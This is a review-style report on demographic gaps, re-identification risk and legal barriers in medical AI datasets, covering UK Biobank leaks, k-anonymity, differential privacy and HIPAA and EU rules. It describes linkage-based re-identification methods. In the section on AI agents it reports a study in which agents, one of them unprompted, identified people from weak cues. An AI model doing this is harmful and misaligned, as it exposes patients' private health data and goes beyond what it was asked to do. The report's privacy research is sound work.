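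China's share is larger among models that have reached patients. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (2026) covered 171 studies of models in real clinical settings. Of the patient groups with a known location, 28.7% came from China, 18.9% from the United States, 4.9% from lower-middle-income countries, and none from low-income countries. The patients these models leave out are therefore better described as poor than as non-Western. Even within China and the United States, most patients came from richer areas.

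### The data behind medical language models

Models that read and write clinical text depend on an even narrower set of sources. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* reviewed 30 studies of models summarising patient records. Nineteen used US data and 26 used English text. Half concerned intensive care, probably because MIMIC makes intensive-care notes unusually easy to obtain. Only four reported any patient demographics.

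Models that combine images with text have a similar foundation. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (2026) compares the role of MIMIC's chest X-rays and their written reports to that of ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that a generation of image-recognition research relied on. Those X-rays all come from adults at one US hospital.

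*Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* warns that a model trained mainly on English may group reports by language instead of by disease in its internal representations. A Spanish report of pneumonia could then be represented far from an English one, and the model would apply less of what it had learned about pneumonia to the Spanish-speaking patient. Translating existing reports might help with this problem, whereas adding more English-speaking patients from under-represented groups would not.

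### When nobody recorded the group

Suppose one dataset has 1,000 patients, of whom 980 are recorded as white and 20 as Black. Black patients are scarce, and the remedy is to recruit more. A second dataset also has 1,000 patients but does not record race, so it might include no Black patients or 300. A developer could train a model on the second dataset, but could not measure the model's performance gap between racial groups, work out its worst-group performance or give Black patients' records more weight.

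Only 2,436 of the 106,950 skin images have a known skin type. If type V and VI skin were as rare in the full set as in those images, there would be about 480 images of it. But the images with a known skin type all come from three datasets made in Brazil and Portugal, so they are a poor basis for estimating skin types in the rest.

Every kind of audit found that demographic records were often missing. The first row of the table covers Wen and colleagues' skin images. The second comes from *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, which examined the data used to test eye-imaging products sold in Europe, Australia and the United States. The third comes from *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer's disease datasets* (2026). The fourth and fifth cover published studies and come from *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) and *Multi-Year Analysis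 of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026). The last comes from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which used the public summaries that accompany new devices.

| What the audit covered | Sex or gender given | Race or ethnicity given |
|---|---|---|
| 106,950 open skin images | 77% | 1% |
| 192 datasets used to test eye-imaging products | 51% | 21% |
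| 24 public Alzheimer's datasets | 63% | 50% |
| About 390 clinical AI studies | 69% | 15% |
| Eye AI studies in leading journals, 2020 to 2023 | 59% | 36% |
| 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 | 43% | 15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the first counts images and the others count datasets, studies or devices. Still, race or ethnicity is missing more often than sex in every row.

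Patients' ethnicity is often missing partly because countries classify people differently. In *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, 56% of the US studies gave ethnicity, compared with 22 of the 326 studies (about 7%) from the rest of the world. In some countries, race may be the wrong category to ask about. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, mention caste and tribe as divisions that can matter more.

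Reporting does not seem to be improving steadily. Among the eye studies funded by the US National Institutes of Health, race and ethnicity appeared more often in 2021 than in 2022 or 2023. Reporting may be better for medical devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic characteristics for only 4.5% of the 691 devices the FDA had cleared by 2023, though the two device audits may have counted differently.

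Where the information exists, it may cover too few people to be useful. Among devices whose makers reported the size of the test sample, the median was 300 patients. A group that made up 5% of a sample that size would have 15 people.

Researchers also leave information unused. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (2026) covered 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products. The researchers gave the number of patients by age, sex or race in 392 of them, but reported how well the product worked for any of those groups in only 83. Many of the other teams could probably have done this analysis with data they already had.

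Fairness researchers often drop patients whose records are incomplete. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* used five public X-ray datasets, all of which included patients' age and sex but only two of which included race, and excluded images that lacked any of the details expected for their dataset. Alderman and colleagues note that records are more likely to be incomplete for people whom health services already serve badly. Dropping incomplete records could therefore remove a disproportionate number of the patients the study is meant to protect.

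### Why a skewed dataset may not mean a skewed model

An auditor counts the patients in a dataset without training a model on them, so an imbalance is only a reason to test for a performance gap. In the heart-scan experiments, for example, the racial mix of the training set mattered far more than its mix of men and women.

Huang and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of racial bias in clinical models. Eight found bias, two did not, and two tested remedies without first measuring a model's bias. One of the two that found no bias examined a neural network that detects a weak heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. About 96% of the patients in its training data were non-Hispanic white, which would have raised concern in an audit of the data, but its AUC was about as high for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients as for white patients.

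A model trained on a balanced dataset can still be biased. The care-management tool was biased because it used the cost of care as a stand-in for illness, and counting patients by race would not have revealed this.

Counting datasets can also mislead readers about what data models learn from. Khan and colleagues list EyePACS, with 88,702 images, and DRIVE, with 40, as one entry each. Yet despite its size, DRIVE is very popular with researchers because experts carefully traced the blood vessels in each image. Audits of open data also leave out data that companies and hospitals keep private, which could be more or less diverse.

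### Two ways to recruit half a million people

UK Biobank and All of Us were both intended for general research use, but they recruited in opposite ways. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank invited about 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its assessment centres. About 5.5% of them, just over 500,000 people, volunteered.

In 2017, Anna Fry and colleagues found that UK Biobank's volunteers were much healthier than the general population, even though their ethnic mix was similar. About 95% were white, close to the figure for that age group in the 2001 census. But the volunteers smoked less and were less likely to live in poor areas. At ages 70 to 74, their death rate was 46% lower than the general population's for men and 56% lower for women.

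If 10% of men in the general population died over some period, compared with 5.4% of the male volunteers, a model calibrated on the volunteers would predict only about half of the deaths in the general population. Recalibration could correct the overall level of predicted risk, as it did for the Framingham score, but it would not add information about illnesses or living conditions that the volunteers rarely had. The problem may be worse for UK Biobank's scans of 100,000 participants, completed in July 2025, because those participants had to volunteer a second time.

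The All of Us programme opened to people across the United States in 2018 and sought out groups that earlier research had neglected. In 2024, its researchers described the first 245,388 participants whose full genomes they had made available. About 77% belonged to a group the programme counts as under-represented, and 46% belonged to an under-represented racial or ethnic minority. The first figure is higher because the programme also counts people with low incomes, disabilities or rural addresses, among others. By early 2025, researchers could use data on more than 633,000 participants.

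All of Us does not match the US population either. It deliberately includes extra patients from small groups, a choice that Rolf and colleagues' formula supports for prediction. But this means a researcher cannot read how common diabetes is in the United States directly from the data. Participants are also volunteers, so those from a neglected group may be healthier or more trusting of doctors than others in the same group.

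### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is an international project that tried to settle what people who create or use health datasets should disclose. Alderman and colleagues published its 29 recommendations in December 2024.

The project began with a review of existing guidance and a survey, which produced 30 draft items. It then used the Delphi method, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds and see revised wording in between. In the first online round, 194 people voted. In the second, 106 voted, and in the third, which covered a single late addition, 71 voted. An item would drop out only if at least 75% voted against it, and none did. In June 2023, 26 people met in Birmingham, England, to discuss every item and kept those that at least 70% supported. They removed three and added one.

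The agreement is somewhat weaker than it may sound. The rule for the online vote made it very hard to reject anything, so the 26 people in the room did the real selection. Alderman and colleagues say the project reached 58 countries, but this includes people who only opened the draft on its website. The online voters came from 25 countries. Alderman and colleagues also acknowledge that working in English will have excluded some people.

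Eighteen of the recommendations are for dataset creators. They should describe which groups the data include, which known groups are missing and why, and how many patients are recorded as "unknown" or "other". They should also explain whether patients reported their own ethnicity or someone else assigned it, and disclose likely errors that differ between groups, such as those in oximeter readings or in labels that use cost as a stand-in for need.

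The other 11 recommendations are for people who use the data to build or test a model. Before testing, they should identify the groups the model is most likely to harm. They should then report its performance for each group, with the margin of error, and look for unexpected gaps. They should also say how they will manage the risks. If they used debiasing, they should describe it, though the recommendations neither endorse nor discourage it.

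The recommendations are that data adequately represent the patients a tool is for, and that developers report any shortfall. They include no quota, such as a minimum share of Black patients. Some people involved in the project wanted specific targets, while those who build datasets worried about the burden. Alderman and colleagues prefer disclosure for several reasons. Which groups matter depends on the disease and the country, and a dataset's creators may not know what others will use it for. No dataset is perfect, so they want people to treat an honest list of limitations as a strength. Recording some details can also endanger patients, for example where homosexuality is a crime, and in such cases the suggested approach is to publish only totals.

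A single quota would be wrong for many models, since the best mix of patients depends on the developer's goal. But disclosing which patients are missing does not add them to the dataset. A team could follow every recommendation by stating that its skin images include no one with type VI skin, and dark-skinned patients would be no better off unless a buyer, funder or regulator then refused the data.

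The UK's medicines and devices regulator included STANDING Together in its plan for reforming the rules on medical software, as a tool for identifying bias. Journal editors and staff from several regulators helped write the recommendations, but following them is voluntary unless journals or regulators require it. Almost all of the devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and the eye studies from 2020 to 2023 came before the recommendations were published, so the audits of those devices and studies could serve as a baseline for measuring whether reporting improves.

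## Evidence on re-identification and the cost of privacy protection

To find out who is missing from a dataset, an auditor needs details such as patients' ethnicity, age and region. The same details can help someone identify a patient, especially one with few similar patients in the data. Protecting those patients may mean deleting or removing detail from the records most needed to build a fair model.

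### The argument for accepting some risk

Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue that the possibility of re-identification should not stop hospitals from sharing large de-identified datasets. Their argument has four steps:

1. The risk of re-identification can never be zero.
2. Known harm from open health data is scarce.
3. Limits on sharing would fall hardest on poorer countries and on groups that the data already leave out.
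4. Society should therefore agree on an acceptable level of risk, share data that fall below it, and punish anyone who re-identifies patients.

The first step rests on a proof by the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. She showed that no useful database can be guaranteed to reveal nothing new about a person, because readers can combine it with what they already know. Suppose a colleague knows that a woman weighs 10 kg more than the average patient at her clinic. If the clinic publishes the average weight, the colleague can work out hers, even if the clinic left her record out. The proof is sound, but it applies to summary figures as much as to individual records, so it cannot show how much extra risk comes from releasing the records.

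Seastedt and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and found few reports of anyone publicly re-identifying people from open health data. They also searched more than 10,000 US news outlets for stories about re-identification from September 2016 to September 2021. Of the 186 stories they found, 143 discussed the issue in theory, 20 covered research, and 23 concerned actual cases, none of which involved health data.

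The plausible reason they give is that criminals who steal medical records usually want names, addresses and financial details, which de-identified data lack. Hacking accounted for 72% of the breaches of identifiable US health data that they analysed, and stealing a hospital's named records is easier than working out the names in a research dataset.

The third step is the least well supported. Seastedt and colleagues expect new rules to make sharing data across borders slower and more expensive, which rich countries can handle more easily. They acknowledge that no data directly support this expectation.

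### Why a lack of reports is weak evidence

Patients can rarely find out that a stranger has identified their record. An insurer that did so would keep quiet, and a patient who later paid more for cover would have no reason to suspect that a research dataset was the cause. If each re-identification had a 1% chance of reaching the news, there would still be about a 37% chance that 100 cases produced no news story.

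The news search could also have missed cases that became public, because it covered one country and five years and relied on terms such as "re-identification" and "deanonymize", which a reporter might not use.

*Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier case in Canada, in which a national broadcaster obtained the government's database of suspected drug reactions. The broadcaster matched one record with published obituaries, identified a 26-year-old woman who had died while taking a drug, and contacted her family. Its story warned the public about the drug, so the re-identification may have done some good, but the database was less anonymous than it seemed.

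### How someone can put a name to a record

Most known re-identification attacks work by linkage, which means matching details in a de-identified record with the same details in a source that includes names. *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data* (Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known example. Latanya Sweeney bought a US voter register and compared it with supposedly anonymous medical data on more than 135,000 people. Using only postcode, date of birth and sex, she found the medical records of the state's governor.

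Postcode, birth date and sex identify people because they combine in so many ways. Over an 80-year span there are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date, so in a postcode area with 10,000 residents, most people have a combination nobody else there has. *Das Reidentifikationspotenzial von strukturierten Gesundheitsdaten* (Drechsler and Pauly, 2024) cites an estimate that the combination of postcode, birth date and sex is unique for 87% of Americans. If the dataset gives only the year of birth, there are 160 combinations of sex and birth year, and each resident shares theirs with about 60 others on average.

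Medical details can be just as distinctive. Drechsler and Pauly mention a hospital where 96% of patients had a unique set of diagnosis codes, although few attackers would know someone's full set. They also describe a public health dataset that met a US de-identification standard. Researchers re-identified almost half of the patients in it who had been in accidents by matching diagnoses and treatment dates with newspaper reports, though this method works only for people whose accidents make the news.

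Images can also be used to link records. Seastedt and colleagues describe a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays to detect whether two images show the same person. It was accurate even when the images were taken years apart and the patient had developed a new disease in between. An attacker would learn only that two unnamed images show the same person. To re-identify the patient, they would need a second image that came with a name, or with details that led to one.

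An image that identifies a patient might come from a careless release. Google cancelled publication of a chest X-ray dataset after discovering that some images still contained patients' details.

### Measured success rates

In *Evaluating the Re-identification Risk of a Clinical Study Report*, Branson, Good and colleagues summarise a 2011 review of 14 published re-identification attacks, six of them on health data. On average, the attackers correctly identified 34% of the health records they targeted. This figure is weak evidence about modern datasets because most of the studies were small, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 74%, and in 12 of the 14 attacks the data did not meet current de-identification standards.

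Only one of the attacks was on health data that met a de-identification standard. The US health department commissioned researchers to match 15,000 hospital records with marketing data on 30,000 people. They found 20 patients who seemed to match, but only two of the matches were correct, or 0.013% of the hospital records. A real attacker could not have checked which two were correct. At the same rate, an attack on a dataset of 500,000 people would correctly identify about 67 of them.

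All 15,000 patients described themselves as Hispanic, so ethnicity could not help distinguish one from another. The low success rate therefore does not show how belonging to a minority affects the risk of re-identification. In a dataset where 3% of patients are Hispanic, knowing that a patient is Hispanic might narrow the search a great deal.

Branson and colleagues also describe later tests in which organisations invited people to attack their data. The last four rows of the table concern UK household surveys, not health data, and the testers could assume that the person they were looking for had taken part.

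| Data attacked | What the testers used | Correct identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 US hospital records | Marketing data | 2 |
| Insurance claims of 113,000 patients | Several methods | 0 |
| 50 records from a labour survey | The web | 6 |
| The same 50 records | The web and a commercial database | 14 |
| 50 records from a spending survey | No code for the type of neighbourhood | 2 |
| The same 50 records | A code for the type of neighbourhood | 18 |

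A stranger who tries to identify people by matching two large files will usually fail, but someone who looks for one person and knows that person is in the data has a much better chance. When 18 staff members tried to find people in British census tables, most of their claims were wrong, and the most accurate claims were about relatives and people they lived with. The most likely attacker may therefore be a former partner, an employer or a neighbour, and a news search is least likely to find attackers of this kind.

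The evidence has not grown much. Behre and colleagues searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few attempts to re-identify patient data that they had to include attacks on other kinds of data. *What is the patient re-identification risk* relies on the same hospital test for its low figure on doctors' written notes. Seastedt and colleagues, however, cite a newer analysis of over a million patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which found the risk low after accounting for an attacker's limited resources.

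### Leaks from UK Biobank in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 showed that research data can leak even when their owner restricts access. UK Biobank gives data only to approved researchers, who agree not to pass them on. Journals often ask these researchers to publish their code, and some researchers accidentally uploaded patient data with it. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal notices to have such files removed from the code-sharing site GitHub. One file held hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants.

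In March 2026, the Guardian used two easily known facts to find one participant in the leaked data. UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, replied that there was no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, he points out that the participant had given the newspaper her own health information, and that anyone else would need similar information from another source.

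The test did not show that a stranger could identify people in bulk. But it confirmed what the survey tests had suggested, since many people's friends and colleagues know two such facts about them, perhaps the month of an operation and a year of birth. Someone who found a person's record could read every other diagnosis in it.

In April, sellers offered UK Biobank data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. Hallam (2026), in *UK*, reports that one listing had data on 500,000 people. UK Biobank (2026) found three listings and believes that nobody bought the data. In at least two cases, people not registered on a project had used a registered colleague's account to export records from UK Biobank's research platform. UK Biobank banned such exports but did not check what users took out.

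UK Biobank learned of the sale from an anonymous tip, and an independent expert concluded that it might never have found out otherwise. This is another reason to doubt that a lack of reports means no incidents occurred. Older copies of the data also remain outside UK Biobank's control. About 1,500 institutions were allowed to download data before mid-2024, when the platform became the normal way to access it, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies.

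These leaks can support opposite conclusions about openness. Advocates of tighter control could say that UK Biobank should have moved everyone onto its platform sooner and checked every export. Advocates of sharing could reply that half a million people's records went on sale and, as far as UK Biobank knows, nobody identified a participant without that participant's help. This reply is weak for now, because a buyer or curious acquaintance who identified someone would have no reason to announce it. UK Biobank's own review found a "lack of hard evidence" about the risk.

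Closing the gap is expensive and delays research. UK Biobank shut the platform to all users in April and decided not to reopen it until it could check exports. Researchers complained of missed thesis deadlines and stalled projects. UK Biobank estimated that checking every export by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it is paying for an automated system. Few hospitals in poorer countries could afford the staff or the system, which gives some support to the third step of Seastedt and colleagues' argument.

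Some privacy protections cost little and need no specialist training. *Ten quick tips for protecting health data*, by three researchers working in South Africa (Lulamba, Mutemaringa and Tiffin, 2025), recommends steps such as rounding measurements and replacing exact values with ranges.

### Losing patients' trust

A leak can also make data less representative if people from already underrepresented groups withdraw. Rocher and Morley argue that minority ethnic groups, who have historical reasons to distrust health services, are the most likely to withdraw and the most likely to suffer from models that fit them badly. They point to Care.data, a planned central database of English family doctors' records, which collapsed in 2016 after 1.5 million people opted out.

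UK Biobank has seen nothing similar so far. By 22 May 2026, only 158 of the about 425,000 participants it had contacted had confirmed that they were withdrawing because of the sale. But UK Biobank's participants are mostly white people who volunteered for research. Patients whose records a health service shares by default could react much more strongly.

### What AI agents may change

De-identification has always protected people partly because re-identification takes effort. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether AI agents, which can search the web and follow up clues by themselves, remove this protection. Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone, and GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 cases when it was asked to. The agents proposed candidates and then looked for evidence to confirm them.

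These were small, controlled tests, and the two real leaks that the researchers revisited were of Netflix film ratings and AOL web searches. The success rates therefore do not carry over to hospital records, although the fall in cost probably does.

El Emam and colleagues' analysis of the Canadian drug database shows that the risk of re-identification depends on how much effort an attacker makes. If a record describes a 44-year-old man who died in Ontario on a certain day, and the obituaries list four such men, someone who picks one at random has a 25% chance of being right. But a determined journalist could call all four families. When the researchers replaced the exact date of each report with the month and year, the risk was low if the attacker checked only one candidate, but all the records were at high risk if the attacker checked every candidate. El Emam and colleagues thought few people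 would check them all, but an AI agent that can search obituaries, news and social media for a few dollars makes this more likely.

UK Biobank now plans to commission research on re-identification that takes the newest AI models into account, including Anthropic's Mythos. It also worries that a model trained on participants' records might reproduce some of those records when prompted.

### How k-anonymity can delete a minority

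A common safeguard is k-anonymity. A dataset is k-anonymous if each patient matches at least k − 1 others on every identifying detail that an outsider might know, such as age, sex and district. Someone who knows these details about a person, and knows that the person is in the data, then has at most a 1 in k chance of picking the right record.

A hospital can reach the chosen k by making details less precise (generalisation) or deleting records (suppression). Suppose it wants k = 5 for a dataset of 1,000 patients, 900 from the majority ethnic group and 100 from a minority. Five age bands, two sexes and three districts divide each ethnic group into 30 cells. If patients are spread evenly, every majority cell has 30 people, while 20 of the minority cells have three people and ten have four.

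All of the minority cells are too small, and no others are, so suppression deletes the records of all 100 minority patients and nobody else. The hospital has other options, but each has a drawback.

| What the hospital does | Majority patients left | Minority patients left | What researchers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes small cells | 900 | 0 | The whole minority group |
| Merges the three districts | 900 | 100 | Differences between districts |
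| Removes ethnicity | 900 | 100 | Any way to compare the two groups |

Merging districts looks best here because it leaves minority cells of 9 to 12 people, but it might not be enough under a stricter rule. Drechsler and Pauly report that the European Medicines Agency recommends a re-identification risk of at most 0.09 for any patient in published clinical trial data, which requires cells of at least 11 or 12 people. At least half of the merged minority cells would be too small.

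Removing ethnicity from a dataset keeps every patient's record, so a model could still learn from them, but nobody could then measure the model's performance gap between the two ethnic groups. Some of the missing ethnicity data that auditors complain about may therefore result from privacy protection rather than carelessness.

Even a k-anonymous dataset can reveal private facts. If all five patients in a cell have HIV, someone who knows that a neighbour belongs to that cell learns the neighbour's diagnosis without knowing which record is theirs. El Emam and colleagues call this attribute disclosure.

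### Differential privacy and small groups

Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee by adding random noise to whatever the data holder publishes, such as a count or a trained model. The noise must be large enough that the published result would be almost as likely if any one patient's record were missing:

chance of a result with the patient ≤ e^ε × chance of the same result without the patient

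In differential privacy, a smaller ε means more privacy. If ε is 0.1, including a patient can raise or lower the chance of any result by about 10% at most, so the result reveals very little about that patient, whatever else the reader knows. The US Census Bureau and Apple both use this method.

Privacy protection reduces accuracy mainly for small groups. One standard way to protect a count is to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, which is 10 people when ε is 0.1. Suppose a hospital's dataset has 900 majority patients and 100 minority patients, and 30% of each group have diabetes (270 and 30 people). An error of 10 people changes the majority's estimated rate by about 1 percentage point and the minority's by 10 points, to 20% or 40%.

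Noise distorts fairness checks even more, because they count only some of the patients in each group. If 20 minority patients are ill and a model misses five of them, noise of 10 people makes the published number of missed cases almost meaningless. Each further answer about the same patients also weakens the privacy guarantee, so answering ten questions within the same total ε requires about ten times as much noise in each answer.

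The usual method of training a model with differential privacy limits how much any one patient can change the coefficients, then adds noise. The limit can have the most effect on patients who differ from the majority, because the model may have to change more to fit their data. In 2021, Vinith Suriyakumar and colleagues trained models this way to predict deaths in hospital and to read chest X-rays. Stronger privacy greatly reduced accuracy, and large demographic groups had a disproportionate influence on the models' predictions.

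Federated learning avoids moving the records, but Seastedt and colleagues warn that bias against one group is harder to notice when each hospital's staff see only their own patients.

### Who bears the risk

An "acceptable" average risk for a dataset can hide a high risk for some of the people in it. In the hospital's original data, someone who knows that a patient is included has on average a 3.3% chance of picking the right record if the patient belongs to the majority and a 30% chance if the patient belongs to the minority. The average over all 1,000 patients is 6%. If society set the limit at an average of 9%, the hospital could release the data unchanged, with minority patients at nine times the risk of majority patients. If the same limit applied to each patient, as in the European recommendation, the hospital would have to delete or blur the minority's records. Seastedt and colleagues'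 fourth step leaves open whether the limit should apply to the average or to each patient.

These percentages are for the worst case. If the dataset covers only 1% of the population and nobody knows who is in it, a cell of three patients corresponds to about 300 people in the population, and an attacker has little idea which of them a given record belongs to. None of the tests that Branson and colleagues describe compared success rates between ethnic groups, so the size of the difference in practice is uncertain.

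Identification also does not always lead to harm. Sachinidis, Albrecht and Hengstler (2026), in *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data*, point out that to cause harm, an attacker must identify a person, learn something new about them and be able to use it against them. They consider this very unlikely for a typical table of laboratory results, but advise more caution with small datasets, rare diseases and stigmatized conditions. For example, a man from a small immigrant community could lose his job or his friends if a leaked record showed that he had HIV.

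The same man may also have the most to gain from being in the data, because a model trained without people like him could work poorly for him. He would bear more of the risk from sharing data and more of the harm from not sharing it, which a policy that weighs total benefits against total risks could overlook.

Recruiting more patients from the minority group would ease the conflict. With 200 minority patients instead of 100, each cell in the example would have six or seven people, and the hospital could reach k = 5 without deleting or blurring any data. With 360, each cell would have 12, enough to meet the European limit. Rolf and colleagues' formula also supports recruiting more minority patients, as a way to improve accuracy.

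Recruiting more patients does not work when a disease is so rare that there are none left to recruit. Sachinidis and colleagues suggest controlled access for such data, so that approved researchers can study records too distinctive to publish. But if the open version of a dataset leaves those patients out, anyone without approval will still build models from the majority's records alone.

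## Legal, institutional and community barriers to sharing

Suppose a US hospital has treated 40,000 intensive-care patients, a third of them Black, and a doctor there wants to release their records as MIMIC's hospital did. A lawyer has to find a legal basis for the release, an ethics board may have to approve it, and somebody has to pay for cleaning the data. The managers have to give up the chance to sell the records and accept the blame if something goes wrong. Any of these people can stop the project, and few gain anything if it succeeds.

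### What US privacy law allows

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA. Its Privacy Rule limits what hospitals, insurers and their contractors may do with identifiable records, but it doesn't restrict de-identified ones. HHS, the US health department, describes two ways to de-identify a dataset.

Under the safe harbor method, the hospital deletes 18 kinds of identifier, including names, telephone numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs and all dates about a patient except the year. It groups ages over 89 into a single category. It must also delete locations smaller than a state, but may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. Finally, the hospital must not know of any way to identify someone from the remaining data.

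Under the second method, expert determination, a person with statistical training judges whether the expected recipients could identify anyone, and documents the reasons for concluding that the risk is "very small". This method can preserve useful details, such as exact dates, if only researchers who have signed an agreement will see them. But the hospital has to find and pay an expert.

Either way, the hospital can then release the records without asking the patients. HHS acknowledges that some risk of re-identification remains.

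Race, ethnicity and sex are not on the safe harbor list, so a hospital that removes them for privacy does more than safe harbor requires. The list does include other details that matter for fairness. Without dates, nobody can check whether Black patients waited longer for a blood gas test. For patients from thinly populated areas, the only location left is the state. The list is the same whether a dataset has four patients from a minority or 4,000, so it gives no extra protection to people who are easy to identify.

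Upcoming changes to HIPAA apparently matter little for sharing health data for machine learning. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a December 2026 report to Congress, covers amendments to the Privacy Rule that take effect on 19 January 2027. HHS says the amendments are meant to help patients see their own records and doctors coordinate care. HHS has postponed its planned changes to the separate Security Rule until July 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine predicts in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that only some of them will survive.

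### Cost, blame and credit inside the hospital

A hospital's own rules may be stricter than the law. In their guidelines for a scientific journal, Sachinidis and colleagues report that three groups of authors had recently told the journal that internal rules barred them from providing individual patient data. The journal now asks such authors to send the editors a copy of the policy, and to let editors and reviewers check the data even if nobody else can. Asking for the policy is sensible because a researcher who does not want to share data can easily blame an unnamed rule.

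Someone then has to prepare the data. In *Is data sharing really good for health?* (2016), Pisani, Aaby and colleagues distinguished three levels of effort, based on their experience of sharing data from poorer countries.

| Level | What the hospital does | Cost | Likely benefit to health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessible | Puts the files online | Low | Uncertain |
| Useable | Also documents them thoroughly | Moderate | Some |
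| Useful | Also checks the data and converts them to a common standard | High | Greatest |

The third level matters most for combining data from different hospitals. If one hospital records room air as 21% oxygen and another leaves the field blank, someone has to notice and correct the difference. Pisani and colleagues found that pooling well-standardised data had led to better doses and better treatment for particular groups of patients. They knew of no published pooled analyses that used unstandardised data from academic repositories. A hospital that can afford to upload its data but not to standardise them may therefore satisfy a funder without helping any patients.

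Managers may also see the records as an asset. In 2018, Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, drew criticism for giving a start-up exclusive access to its archive of 25 million tissue slides. An exclusive deal can pay for cleaning and scanning that nobody would otherwise do, and records lose much of their commercial value once anyone can have them.

The risk of blame also discourages hospitals from sharing data. In 2017, Britain's data protection regulator ruled that the Royal Free hospital trust in London had broken the law by giving Google's DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients. Releasing de-identified data to researchers is very different, but a cautious manager may not draw the distinction. Whoever approved a release is easy to blame if the data leaks, but if the hospital refuses and a model built elsewhere later fails its Black patients, people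 are unlikely to trace the failure to the refusal.

A doctor who prepares a dataset for sharing may spend two years on it and have nothing to show a promotion committee. Universities mainly reward published papers, and preparing a dataset does not usually make someone an author of the papers that use it. *What constitutes equitable data sharing in global health research?* (Evertsz, Bull and Pratt, 2023) suggests that funders and universities count the studies that use a researcher's data, much as they count citations. This would reward sharing without listing people as authors of work they did not do, but it would also favour data on common diseases, which more people want to use.

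### Limits on sending US data abroad

A hospital that satisfies HIPAA may still be unable to share its data with everyone. In 2025, the United States began restricting the transfer of large amounts of personal data to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The Justice Department says these countries could use such data for purposes including blackmail and espionage.

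The restrictions apply to health data on more than 10,000 Americans and genomic data on more than 100. The hospital's 40,000 records would count, even though they are de-identified. The rule also covers people who mainly live in one of the six countries, and companies or institutions based there. It bans data brokerage (sales, licences and similar deals) and giving access to bulk genomic data. It allows employment, investment and supplier agreements if the parties take specified security measures. A US organisation that sells or licenses data to a recipient in any other country must also forbid them by contract to pass it on to the six. Morrison Foerster's *NIH Adopts Bulk Sensitive Data Policy Beyond DOJ Rule Requirements* (2025) confirms that all the requirements were in effect by October 2025.

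The rule exempts data that is already lawfully public, including data in freely available, open-access repositories. This gives the hospital an odd incentive to share records less carefully, because it may have to turn away a researcher in Shanghai if it makes people register and sign an agreement, but not if it lets anyone download the records. PhysioNet, the website that distributes MIMIC, now blocks users in the six countries from certain controlled-access datasets. Its *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* describes this as a legal obligation and "not a judgment" on the researchers' work.

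In its *Implementation Update* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) separately closed its controlled-access repositories to institutions in the six countries from 4 April 2025. The University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025) reports that the ban covered 21 databases and halted projects that used them with collaborators in those countries. Universities have been adding their own checks. Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026) reports that the University of California, Los Angeles announced a review process in October 2026, and that more than a dozen other universities had already complied with the federal restrictions.

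These rules limit who can look for faults in US datasets, though they don't make the datasets less diverse. Much of the work on medical AI that has reached patients comes from China, and a team there can no longer use these repositories to test whether its model works for Black Americans. Researchers in Cuba, Iran and Venezuela also lose access, and they have far fewer alternatives.

### European privacy law and the European Health Data Space

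The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, treats data on health and ethnic origin as especially sensitive. An organisation may process such data only under an exception, such as the patient's explicit consent or scientific research under a law that provides safeguards. National laws differ, so a project that is legal in one country may need a different legal basis in another.

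The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but it has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers, so a hospital must judge whether anyone could identify a patient by means they are reasonably likely to use. A dataset that meets HIPAA's standard could therefore still be personal data in Europe. In September 2025, the EU's highest court made sharing somewhat easier by ruling that coded records are not necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify the people in them. European hospitals can publish data under these rules, as Amsterdam's university hospital did when it released an intensive-care database similar to MIMIC (Seastedt et al.).

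The EU has chosen a different model in the European Health Data Space, a regulation that came into force in March 2025. It will require hospitals and other data holders to make many kinds of records available for research. A researcher will apply to a national health data access body for a permit. If the body approves, it will collect the records and put them in a secure environment, from which the researcher can take only anonymous results. Permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, but the regulation forbids using the data for advertising or to raise someone's insurance premium.

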